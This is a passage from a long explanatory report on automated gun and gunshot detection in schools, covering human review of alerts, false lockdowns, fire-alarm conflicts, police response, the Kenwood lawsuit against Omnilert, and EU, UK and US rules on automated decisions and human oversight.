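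The share also grows if the person and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. If the machine is three times as good as the person, the share is under 10 per cent when their thresholds are similar and 40 to 50 per cent when one threshold is more than ten times the other. A reviewer who worries much more than the vendor about sending armed police to a child will therefore overrule the machine more often, even if the reviewer is worse than the machine at recognising guns. This could be a good reason to have a school employee review alerts, if the school wants its own values to decide doubtful cases.

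The model predicts that reviewers will contribute less as detectors improve, unless they have evidence the machine lacks. Douer and Meyer therefore call simple demands to keep a person in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". Their calculation may overstate the contribution of a remote reviewer who sees only the flagged picture, because it assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties. The model also does not include time, so it cannot show how much a reviewer's contribution falls when they have five seconds instead of two minutes.

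Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into categories with help from systems of differing quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how much they thought they had. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had an excellent system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. A weak reviewer can therefore make a strong detector's decisions worse by relying on it too little, the opposite of the error Skitka found.

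In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms, and argued that they assume abilities people mostly don't have. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often fail to improve its decisions. Green argues that such policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting officials and vendors avoid blame for it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and, before relying on human oversight, to produce evidence that people can do it.

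Green's objection is strongest for predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Deciding whether a picture shows a gun is easier, and the safety staff at Kenwood did it correctly. But his demand for evidence still applies. A vendor that sells human review should be able to state how many staged false alarms its reviewers reject and how many staged guns they catch, because years in the army or police are weak evidence of how well they do this.

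### A simulated comparison from computer security

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) directly compared human review with automatic action, but only on a simulated company network. Software monitored the network for signs of break-ins over two days, and a language model classified each alert as malicious, benign or uncertain. To contain an attack, the system isolated the account or machine involved.

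Under one policy, a simulated person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the system acted immediately on alerts the model classified as malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence, closed those it classified as benign, and sent the rest to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain them | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
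| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped roughly half as many attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency. Raising the required confidence to 95 per cent reduced this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful.

The detection software caught only 39 of the 73 attacks, so no reviewer could have contained the other 34. Of the 39 it caught, human review contained 82 per cent and automatic containment 44 per cent. Automatic containment missed many of the others because the model could also dismiss alerts, and dismissed some that were real attacks. The two median times cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much faster automation would contain the same attack.

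Schools can avoid this loss by letting software start a response but not close an alarm. Canale's automatic policy let it do both. A system that locked a corridor at once and still sent every alert to a guard would respond faster without letting the software dismiss a real threat, though the guard would have just as many alerts to review.

The simulation cannot show whether people catch errors, because it modelled the human only as a delay drawn from a distribution of working hours. Real analysts misjudge alerts, get tired and overlook messages. The simulated network had 73 attacks in two days, whereas a school may have none in a century. With attacks that common, 14 of the 16 daily actions were justified. In a place with almost no attacks, the same software would still take two wrongful actions a day, and nearly every action would be a mistake. Isolating an engineer's account for half an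 hour also does far less harm than pointing a gun at a pupil. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would affect little, which is close to the argument for limited delegation in schools.

### What a working check needs

A reviewer first needs time to do more than glance at the picture. Baltimore County's staff took one to two minutes, while ZeroEyes advertises three to five seconds. Using the invented figures from the earlier act-first example, if review takes two minutes, acting first is worthwhile once just under 2 per cent of alarms are true. A school that wants both careful review and a fast response could quietly lock a few doors immediately and give the reviewer two minutes to decide about everything else.

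Time for review is useful only if the reviewer can find evidence that the software didn't use. In Oviedo, a call to the school office could have revealed that pupils were in costume. Skitka's results suggest that the system should show such evidence automatically, because people often don't look for it themselves. The screen could list the day's drama rehearsals, band practice and dress-up events beside each alert at almost no cost.

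Reviewers also need the authority to reject alerts. A reviewer may find it safer to approve a doubtful one, since rejecting a true alarm could bring blame for several deaths, while the company's policy on doubtful pictures can justify approving a false one. Before signing a contract, a school should find out what the vendor tells its reviewers to do when they are unsure, and whether the school can change that instruction. It could also ask how often reviewers reject alerts. If they approve nearly everything, the review delays the response and stops few false alarms.

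A reviewer's rejection must also stop everyone who could act on the alert. The simplest way is to alert only the reviewers at first, and to tell principals and police after the reviewers approve. Staff near a real gunman would then learn of the danger a minute or two later. A school unwilling to accept this delay could send the alert to more people but mark it as unverified. It could then have a cancellation replace the picture on every phone, even while someone is zooming in on it, because a second text message is too easy to miss.

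A principal who believes they have seen a gun should always be allowed to call the police, so the police dispatcher needs to see the alert's current status, or at least have a safety office phone number that someone always answers. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who checked at 7:17 would have learned that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier.

The whole chain can fail even if each part works, so a school should test it from the first picture to the dispatcher's desk. It could agree the tests with the police in advance, then send reviewers staged alerts at random times, some showing replica guns and others showing harmless objects such as umbrellas and clarinets. If the reviewers rejected all of 100 harmless pictures, the school could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that they approve fewer than about 3 per cent of similar false alarms. The tests could also measure how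 long each cancellation takes to reach everyone who received the alert.

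## What a wrongful action costs and whether it can be undone

However carefully a school tests its reviewers, some false alarms will get past them. The harm depends on the action. A full lockdown may take an hour to end, and nobody can reverse a police shooting.

### False lockdowns started by people and software

At 11:17 a.m. on 18 August 2022, the alarm system at Matanzas High School in Palm Coast, Florida, played an emergency tone for a second or two. The school called a "Code Red" lockdown as a precaution. About 40 sheriff's units responded, a helicopter hovered overhead, and deputies searched building by building, according to the local news site FlaglerLive. The search ended at about 12:30 p.m. The sheriff first heard that the supplier had run a test without warning anyone. The school district later explained that technicians had rebooted the system the day before, and that its calendar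 contained an alarm that nobody knew about.

Panic buttons cause false lockdowns too. In March 2024, a staff member at Green Bay West High School in Wisconsin set off a lockdown by pressing a badge too many times while calling for help with a fight. A parent told WTAQ (2024) that the flashing light and loud buzzer made her daughter and other students flee the building. At Naperville Central High School in Illinois, a staff member accidentally set off a lockdown on 25 February 2025, less than three weeks after staff had trained on the badges. Central Times, the school's student newspaper, reports that some loudspeakers did not play the warning and some alarm lights kept flashing after the all-clear. Some people may therefore not have known that the lockdown had begun, and others may not have known that it had ended.

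An alarm at Peekskill Middle School in New York State reached police at 12:41 p.m. one January day. The district said only that an error had triggered it. Five minutes after the alarm, a pupil hiding under a desk texted her family that it was "a real lockdown". Her grandmother told the Peekskill Herald that the official message came at about 1:34. The district replied that it has to confirm the details before sending a message, and that its system can take up to 45 minutes to dial every number.

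These cases show that schools without automatic detection also have false lockdowns. But they do not show that sensors would cause fewer, because nobody has published how often badges and alarm software fail across many schools. A school that installs sensors will usually keep its panic buttons, so the sensors' false alarms will add to the existing ones.

The Matanzas lockdown also lasted far longer than the wrongful restriction in the earlier act-first example, which ended after 30 seconds, when the reviewer rejected the alarm. At the same invented rate of 0.01 units of harm a second, a lockdown lasting 73 minutes adds about 44 units to the 20 it does at the start. Acting first would then be justified only if at least about 18 per cent of alarms were true, up from 6 per cent. A school that wants to lock first therefore needs a way to end a false lockdown quickly, and a police search of every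 room makes that much harder.

### How long the fear lasts

Drills are a poor way to study how people react to a false warning of attack, because people who believe the warning think the danger is real. The best evidence comes from Hawaii, where the state's emergency agency mistakenly warned of a ballistic missile on 13 January 2018 and took 38 minutes to cancel the warning. The University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes how researchers analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived there, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it.

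Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the all-clear, for a total of roughly 9 per cent. It stayed high for at least two days among some people. Twitter users shared the official corrections 35,000 times, but some people were unsure whether to believe them. Cancelling an alarm does not immediately undo the fear, but the rise in anxiety during the wait is a good reason to cancel it quickly.

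The size of the effect is uncertain. Warren, in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, points out that emotional words may be a poor guide to what people feel. A missile alert also differs from a lockdown, which affects one building and may end within minutes. However, a pupil hiding in silence may hear armed officers outside the door and take them for the gunman. A parent commenting on the FlaglerLive article wrote that pupils at Matanzas had texted their parents goodbye. But Kara Minn, a teacher there, told the sheriff that she felt safe when she heard deputies in the corridor.

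Research on drills can suggest which pupils may need the most help after a false lockdown. *Drills or Distress* (Temple, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2,033 students who reported how stressful they found active-shooter drills. Girls were more likely to be anxious afterwards, as were students with a disability, probable anxiety or suicidal thoughts. The same groups may well find a false lockdown harder, but the study did not measure that. Most false lockdowns also lack the planned teaching that drills are supposed to provide.

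A camera alarm can also do harm by singling out a child, whereas a false gunshot alarm does not usually point to anyone. After the clarinet alarm in Oviedo, the principal asked families to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", according to WKMG News 6. The principal's message partly blamed the boy for a lockdown that the software and its reviewers had started.

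### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

Locking a door is easy to reverse only if people inside can still get out. Fire rules protect exits because people who cannot open a door may die before help arrives.

When the power fails, a fail-safe electric lock opens and a fail-secure one stays locked from the corridor side. Magnetic locks are fail-safe because the magnet holds only while current flows. A fail-secure lock can still be opened from inside with a mechanical handle. "Safe" here refers to fire, and during an attack, a power cut that opens every magnetic lock could be disastrous. A fail-secure lock with a working inside handle usually suits a classroom better, because it stays locked against an intruder during a power cut without trapping the people inside.

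Fire rules sometimes allow doors to stay locked when an alarm sounds. For locked stair doors, the International Building Code, the basis of many American building codes, requires only that someone can release them with a signal from a fire command centre or another location. Firefighters usually operate the switch, according to iDigHardware (2018), a website about door hardware. This leaves the decision to a person who can find out whether there is a fire or a gunman.

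A school can't assume its existing doors meet the rules. The Texas State Fire Marshal's Office lists doors that need a swipe card to get out, with no motion sensor or button as an alternative, among the most common violations in state buildings. If a lockdown command also disabled the cards in such a building, it would trap everyone behind those doors, making a fairly mild action dangerous without any change to the detector.

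Some schools add a second lock by hand. Soule (2026), in *Lock company says Florida education officials overstepped authority with classroom restrictions*, reports a dispute over a new Florida law that authorises such devices for emergencies. Nightlock, which makes a metal barricade that fits into a floor plate, claims that the state education department wrote rules to undermine the law. These devices make a false alarm slower to undo, because a guard cannot release them from a screen like an electric lock.

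### When a fire alarm contradicts a lockdown

A fire alarm sends people out of their rooms and may unlock doors, whereas a lockdown keeps people inside behind locked doors. In two of the worst American school shootings of recent years, gunfire set off the fire alarm, which signalled people to leave when they needed to lock down.

On 14 February 2018 a former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Nobody had pulled a fire alarm, but according to a timeline from NBC Miami, one sounded at 2:22:38 p.m., about a minute after the first shots. The official inquiry's *Draft Findings & Recommendations* (MSDHS Public Safety Commission, 2019) attributes the alarm to muzzle flash interrupting a detector's beam of light, smoke from the gun, dust shaken from ceiling tiles by the shots, or some combination of these. A campus monitor called the first Code Red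 2 minutes and 16 seconds after the alarm.

During that interval, the alarm signalled people to leave while the gunman was still shooting. The commission found that every teacher in the building who evacuated had heard the fire alarm first, while every teacher who kept a class inside had heard gunfire first. None recalled hearing the Code Red over the loudspeakers. WFTV reports that more than 100 students walked down a stairwell thinking it was a fire drill. When they heard shots, they ran back towards their classrooms, but some doors had locked behind them. Doors kept locked all day can therefore shut pupils out when they need shelter, just as automatic locks can.

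The fire alarm may have done even more harm at the Covenant School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 27 March 2023. The attacker shot a custodian while standing beneath a smoke detector, and the gunsmoke set it off. The alarm released the magnetic locks on doors between the school and the church that shares its building, as state fire codes require, according to Metro Nashville Police Department's *Investigative Case Summary* (2025). Classes lined up and walked towards the exits.

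The attacker came up a stairwell just as a class was about to go down it, and shot three children and a substitute teacher who had come to help with the evacuation. The principal, who did not know about the attack, went to find out why the alarm was sounding and met the attacker in a corridor. Of the six people who died, five had left a classroom or office because of the fire alarm.

A more accurate smoke detector would have done the same. The detector was right that there was smoke, and the mistake was to treat smoke as proof of a fire that people should escape. Counts of false alarms would not reveal this weakness, because there was a real threat in the building. A designer therefore has to consider what besides the expected danger could cause a correct reading, as well as how often the sensor is wrong.

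Tennessee has since added a human check to the automated response to school fire alarms. The Tennessee General Assembly's *HB1644* (2023) requires schools to have a procedure for determining the cause of a fire alarm, including a possible shooting. Schools had to put the procedure into practice by 1 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1644* (2024). The Tennessee Department of Education's *Fire Alarm Delayed Evacuation Response Guidance* (2024) suggests letting a designated person investigate before the school evacuates. That person must have "absolute authority" to order everyone out if they find signs of fire. The lockdown warning must also sound different from the fire alarm.

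Waiting for the check can be fatal in a real fire. Investigating can also be dangerous, as it was for Covenant's principal. A school could reduce both risks by having someone look at the cameras near the detector before anyone walks there. More automation might also help. If a gunshot sensor and a smoke detector in the same corridor both raise an alarm, gunsmoke is a more likely explanation than if only the smoke detector had gone off.

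A lock that bars entry but always opens from inside can serve both fire evacuation and lockdown, so the conflict over doors is fairly simple to solve. The conflict over what people should do is harder, because a class cannot hide and leave at the same time. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why Fire Alarm and Lockdown Systems Remain Disconnected in K-12 Schools* (2026) attributes part of the problem to fire alarms, access control and lockdown hardware being specified separately and checked separately at installation. Borelli (2026), in *Security Lessons Schools Can't Afford to Ignore*, adds that most schools have still not dealt with the gaps that Covenant exposed, including the need to tell one alarm from another. A school could find many of these conflicts in an afternoon by setting off both alarms in an empty building and recording what each door and loudspeaker does.

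### Calling off the police

A school that cancels its own alert may still be unable to recall the armed officers responding to it. The cancellation may not reach them, as happened at Kenwood. Even if it does, they may have good reason to keep searching, because the person cancelling could be mistaken or speaking under threat. At Matanzas, deputies were still completing their checks at 12:25 p.m., when the district's spokesman told FlaglerLive that the alarm had gone off inadvertently.

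The drive to a call is dangerous. Gillooly (2019) lists three effects of a high-priority police call: more cars go, officers drive fast enough to endanger other people, and they arrive prepared for danger. Rick Staly, the sheriff who responded to Matanzas, complained that a false alarm risks deputies' lives on the road and can delay the response to other calls. Cancelling the call when officers are halfway there removes only the risk from the rest of the drive.

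The expectation of a gun is the most worrying effect, and there is good experimental evidence for it. Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. Each heard a call about a possible trespasser, then met a man on a large screen who quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) gives the results:

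| What the dispatcher added to the first call | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

Being told about a gun more than doubled the error rate, and the difference in wording very probably caused the increase, because Taylor assigned officers to the groups at random. But every officer in the experiment faced a man making a sudden and ambiguous movement, so 62 per cent is not the chance that police will shoot someone after a false gun alert. The police who confronted the pupils in the crisps and clarinet cases did not fire.

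No group was told about a gun and then told that the report was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether a cancellation removes the expectation. But the last row suggests that accurate, specific information helps a good deal. Telling officers that the boy is carrying a clarinet may do more good than telling them only that the school has cancelled the alert. If nobody has checked the picture, the dispatcher should say so instead of reporting a person with a gun.

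The harm can be permanent even when a person makes the original report. In 2014, police in Cleveland, Ohio, responded to a call about someone pointing a gun at people and shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. He had been playing with an airsoft pistol, a replica that fires plastic pellets. A sensor alert nearly led to the same result in the ShotSpotter case described earlier, where the shot missed the boy. COPA (2024), Chicago's civilian police oversight office, confirms that nobody used a gun against the officers and that they recovered no weapon. If the shot had hit the boy, no procedure for cancelling alerts could have undone the injury.

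### What repeated alarms do to trust

False alarms that cause no injuries can still make the next real alarm less effective. Robb Elementary School in Uvalde had 47 "secure" or lockdown alerts, about three a week, between February and May 2022, the month of the attack. Police chases near the school caused about 90 per cent of them. The Hill quotes the Texas House committee's finding that these alarms contributed to "a diminished sense of vigilance".

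Most of those alerts were about real police chases nearby, but they still taught staff that an alert rarely meant danger inside the school. A detector could have the same effect by correctly reporting harmless guns, such as those of visiting police officers. It is difficult to say how much the alerts slowed anyone at Uvalde, because some staff never received the warning.

Repeated false alarms could cancel out the advantage of automation by making people slower to react. In the earlier worked example, skipping a thirty-second review prevented 300 units of harm in a real attack. The school could lose all of that benefit if false alarms made people thirty seconds slower to hide. A door that locks itself works whether or not people trust the alarm, but pupils still have to stay behind it, and staff who are tired of false alarms may prop it open or demand that the school switch the system off.

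Families can also lose trust in the system. Kylee Ciullo, the parent who defended the system in Oviedo, told WKMG that people were joking about what would happen if someone brought a tuba to school. She worried they had concluded that the technology did not work. Jin Kim, a former FBI agent who advises the makers of the Guardian gunshot detector, describes a similar effect inside organisations in Security Management's *Using Gunshot Detection Technology to Mitigate Human Fallibility*. He warns that false alarms leave "scars" and recommends telling people quickly that there was no gunfire. Both that and an honest account of the cause would probably help. Matanzas took about two hours to give its final explanation, and some Peekskill families were still waiting for one when the newspaper went to press.

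### Alarms that someone causes on purpose

Anyone who can trigger an alarm can also trigger the automated response. That person might be a bored pupil, someone with a grudge or an attacker who wants people to move. An intruder in the computer network could do the same without going near the building.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *HB7002* (2023), an earlier bill, warned of the most serious version of this danger, in which an active shooter might deliberately set off a fire alarm and lead staff and pupils to "respond to the wrong emergency". Fire alarms have carried this risk for generations, but each new connection between a sensor and a door, a loudspeaker or the police adds another response that someone could trigger.

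Human confirmation helps only if the reviewer has evidence outside the control of whoever caused the alarm. People can also be deceived, as in "swatting", where a caller invents an emergency so that armed police will rush to someone else's address. But a reviewer who checks other evidence may recognise a hoax even when it matches everything the software uses to detect a gun.

Deliberate alarms also weaken the statistics used to justify automatic action, because a sensor's past false alarm rate predicts its future rate only if the causes stay much the same. Once people learn that a certain alarm empties the school or brings the police, some may start causing it, and ten years with few false alarms would not have predicted the change. Requiring two sensors to agree also offers less protection, because a person who intends to fool both can make both err at once.

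The safest approach is to automate only actions that are of little use to someone abusing the system. A prankster gains almost nothing from making a few classroom doors lock quietly against entry, and an attacker gains even less. Commands that open doors, move people into corridors or summon armed officers are far more useful to both, so they should require a person's approval. Where fire safety rules require such a command to be automatic, there should be a plan for alarms raised when there is no fire.

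### Ranking the actions

The table lists actions from those a school can undo most fully and quickly to those it may never be able to undo, assuming doors always open from the inside. The order is a judgement based on the cases above, since no study has compared all these actions directly.

| Action | How quickly the school can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Show the alert to one guard | Seconds | A few moments of lost attention, and less trust if it happens often |
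| Lock the outer doors against entry | Seconds | Someone has waited outside |
| Quietly lock one corridor's classrooms against entry | Seconds, if a guard is at the desk | Usually nothing, unless a pupil is shut out during a real attack |
| Send an unchecked alert to many staff | Minutes, but some may miss the correction | Someone may already have called the police |
| Announce a lockdown of the whole building | Minutes at best, and over an hour at Matanzas | Fear that may last for days, and slower reactions next time |
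| Unlock doors and order people out | Minutes if there is no threat | Deaths, if there is a gunman in the building |
| Send armed police to a reported gun | Uncertain, because officers may not stop | Injury or death, and lasting fear of the police |

Several of these actions are equally quick to cancel, so cancellation speed is a poor measure of reversibility. After a full lockdown, the doors can be back to normal in seconds, but the pupils take longer to recover.

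The order also depends on the equipment and on who responds. A lock that people can open from the inside only with a swipe card belongs near the bottom of the table, because it could trap them in a fire. An alert to one guard moves down several rows if that guard is an armed police officer who will run towards the pupil shown in the image.

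## Who is answerable, and what the law requires

Several organisations usually contribute to a false alarm that ends in handcuffs, and each can blame another.

| Party | What it controls | How it may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The detector's accuracy, its default threshold and the advertising | It overstated the accuracy or hid a known limit |
| Installer | Camera positions and the list of connected doors | A camera had no view of a corridor, or the wrong doors locked |
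| School or building owner | Which actions are automatic, who receives alerts and how staff train | A cancellation did not reach everyone |
| Reviewer | Whether to approve an alert | They approved a harmless picture or rejected a real gun |
| Police | Whether to stop, search or use force | They relied on the alert and ignored other evidence |

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies, uses the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can attribute to a single person or organisation. In some gaps, nobody deserves the blame, or nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an "active responsibility" gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Kenwood High School seems to have had this last kind of gap. Matthews reports that the state inspector general found weaknesses in school procedures that let staff pass cancelled alerts to the police as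 possible threats.

### The Kenwood lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Taki Allen and three teammates sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County over the search at Kenwood. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as the company Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials.

The students accuse the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully, school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. The complaint relies on the US and Maryland constitutions as well as negligence law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such detectors until they have trained their staff and have adequate procedures for verifying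 alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the students' fear. In late November the case was at its earliest stage, and no court had tested the allegations.

Some of the allegations go further than the official findings. The complaint treats more than 99 per cent of the district's alerts as false positives. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, and Matthews notes that some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

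The complaint also alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers saw the picture first, failed to spot the mistake and forwarded it. The district's timeline does not include this step. The inspector general did find that the company's monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged. If fewer than 1 per cent of the rest required the police, then fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 did.

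According to the complaint, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that the object was a gun. A principal or police officer could easily mistake that figure, like the score in the music stand example, for the chance that a pupil is armed. Whether Omnilert explained the difference may matter to the negligence claim.

The officers will probably argue that they relied in good faith on a report of an armed person. American courts let officers act on a colleague's bulletin, but whoever issued it must have had reasonable suspicion. A police official had already helped to cancel this alert, so the students can argue that the department lacked reasonable suspicion. But federal law often shields individual officers unless they violated a clearly established right, and it makes a county pay only for its own policies or customs. A court could find the search unlawful and still find nobody liable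 under federal law. The county might still be liable under Maryland's constitution, because Maryland courts hold local governments responsible when their employees violate that constitution.

Omnilert is also being sued over a missed detection. In May 2026 a student injured in the Antioch shooting sued the company and the firm that installed and maintained its system there. The complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility can limit detection. Because a maker can be sued over both misses and false alarms, it has a strong incentive to forward doubtful pictures and leave the decision to the customer.

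### Blaming the person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, the public often blames the nearest operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because blaming them protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Even so, newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. The software had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the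 safety driver, who had apparently been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish expects operators to take the blame mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, and doesn't claim that they always do. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the software after months of work. Elish's argument concerns public perception, not legal liability.

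A remote reviewer who has five seconds and one misleading picture is an obvious candidate for this kind of blame. The principal at Kenwood is a less clear case. She chose to report the alert, but she may have had no say in who received alerts or how a cancellation appeared on a phone. The complaint's allegation that she never acknowledged the cancellation is compatible with the inspector general's finding that the design of the messages made it easy to miss. The lawsuit departs from the pattern Elish describes because it names the company and the public bodies as well as individuals.

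People can also shift blame onto the machine. According to the complaint, one officer at Kenwood muttered about "stupid AI cameras". The software made the first mistake, but it had no part in the decision to send police after a cancellation.

Companies such as Cobalt AI record the name of whoever approves an alert, which helps investigators but, on Elish's argument, also makes that person convenient to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users while the supplier disclaims responsibility for later harm. A fairer record would include what the reviewer's screen showed, how long they had to decide and what instructions the company had given them about doubtful pictures.

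### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

This right probably does not cover a gunshot sensor that locks a corridor. The lock affects everyone there, but the system has made no decision about a particular person and may not have used any personal data. The right is more likely to cover a camera that singles out a pupil, because the picture is personal data and sending armed officers to that pupil could well count as a significant effect. The clearest case would be a door that uses face recognition to refuse entry to a banned visitor, if being shut out affects that visitor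 seriously enough.

A decision reviewed by a human falls outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has real influence over it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company's credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a gun alert that officers almost always follow might count as an automated decision, even though an officer formally makes the final choice. But a court might not accept the comparison, because a credit score describes a person's finances and an alert describes an object in a picture. A separate EU directive covers automated decisions by the police.

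Even where Article 22 applies, its safeguards are of little use in an emergency. They include the rights to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision, but a pupil could use these rights only after the doors had reopened or the officers had left.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates system design. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to a summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to override the system and be aware that they may rely on it too much.

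It is doubtful whether a gun detector counts as high-risk. The Act's list includes education, but only for uses such as admissions and exam monitoring, not school security. The list also includes systems that dispatch the police or other emergency services. On one reading, a detector that summoned the police by itself would be high-risk, while the same detector connected only to a lock would not. That reading would fit the ranking of actions by the harm they can do, but legislators were probably thinking of emergency call centres.

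Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to cameras that recognise guns instead of faces. EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement and border control where two checks would be disproportionate.

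None of these duties of human oversight applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to take effect:

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning to understand AI | February 2025 | Already applies, with revised wording |
| Human oversight of systems on the high-risk list, including confirmation by two people | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
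| Human oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement in practice depends on whether each country has set up its authority. A European school that bought a gun detector today would have to help its staff understand the system, but the AI Act would not yet require anyone to check the alerts.

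### Britain's more permissive rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a rule that generally permits automated decisions. An organisation that makes a significant decision automatically must tell the person, let them respond, and give them a way to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone.

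The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. A school could not avoid the safeguards by having someone approve every alert without looking. But the law does not set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to have evidence that the software lacked, so courts and the regulator will have to decide what counts as meaningful.

British police can in some circumstances make an automated decision without first offering these safeguards, for example to protect public security. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This rule lets police act first and review afterwards, an approach that is unsuited to actions nobody can undo.

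### American enforcement without a general rule

The United States has no general federal law that gives people a comparable right to human review. Legislatures can require a check for a particular alarm, as Tennessee did for fire alarms in schools. Otherwise, whether a person reviews a weapon alert depends largely on contracts and local policy. A federal regulator can also act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive their customers.

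In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters thousands of times. Employees followed people around shops, searched them or called the police. In each case a person, not the system, carried out the response, but the FTC complained that Rite Aid had not trained its employees properly, tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong.

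In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In one incident, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing at school. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The same reasoning could apply to any maker that promised zero false alarms without evidence.

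Both cases came after the harm had occurred, and this kind of enforcement is a poor way to change how schools and police respond. The FTC mainly regulates businesses, so it could object to a misleading promise in a vendor's leaflet but could hardly set a public school district's alert procedures.

NFPA 3000, the American standard for active-shooter programmes, might fill some of the gap. According to *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, it sets the minimum elements of a programme but leaves policies and tactics to the local organisation. The guide's publisher sells AI detection and benefits from that freedom, but its reading is plausible for a standard about planning. If it is right, a school could follow NFPA 3000 and still let one camera alert lock the whole building, provided its emergency plan gave the system that authority. Following the standard would therefore be weak evidence that the school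 had chosen a sensible threshold.

### A judgement or a signature

A law can require a person to approve an alert far more easily than it can ensure that the person considers the alert carefully. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain that checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while tests with real users are expensive and have to cover many different settings. A checklist for a gun detector might confirm that a school has appointed a reviewer, trained them and given them a button to reject alerts, but the school would still pass if the reviewer was tired and approved everything.

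*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even feeling responsible depends on having a real choice. In the experiment, 274 people watched video from a simulated delivery drone and chose how to deal with ten emergencies. An AI system left them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

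Participants with only one action to choose felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seemed to be assigned to no one. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The participants were not experts and no real drone was at risk, so the result may not carry over to professional reviewers. The study also measured how responsible people felt, not whether they used good judgement. Participants with a single action made the best decisions, because the AI always left the right action available when there was one.

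A reviewer who expects to be blamed for wrongly dismissing a gun alert may feel unable to dismiss any. A legal duty of human review is therefore weak unless the law also protects reviewers who make reasonable mistakes.

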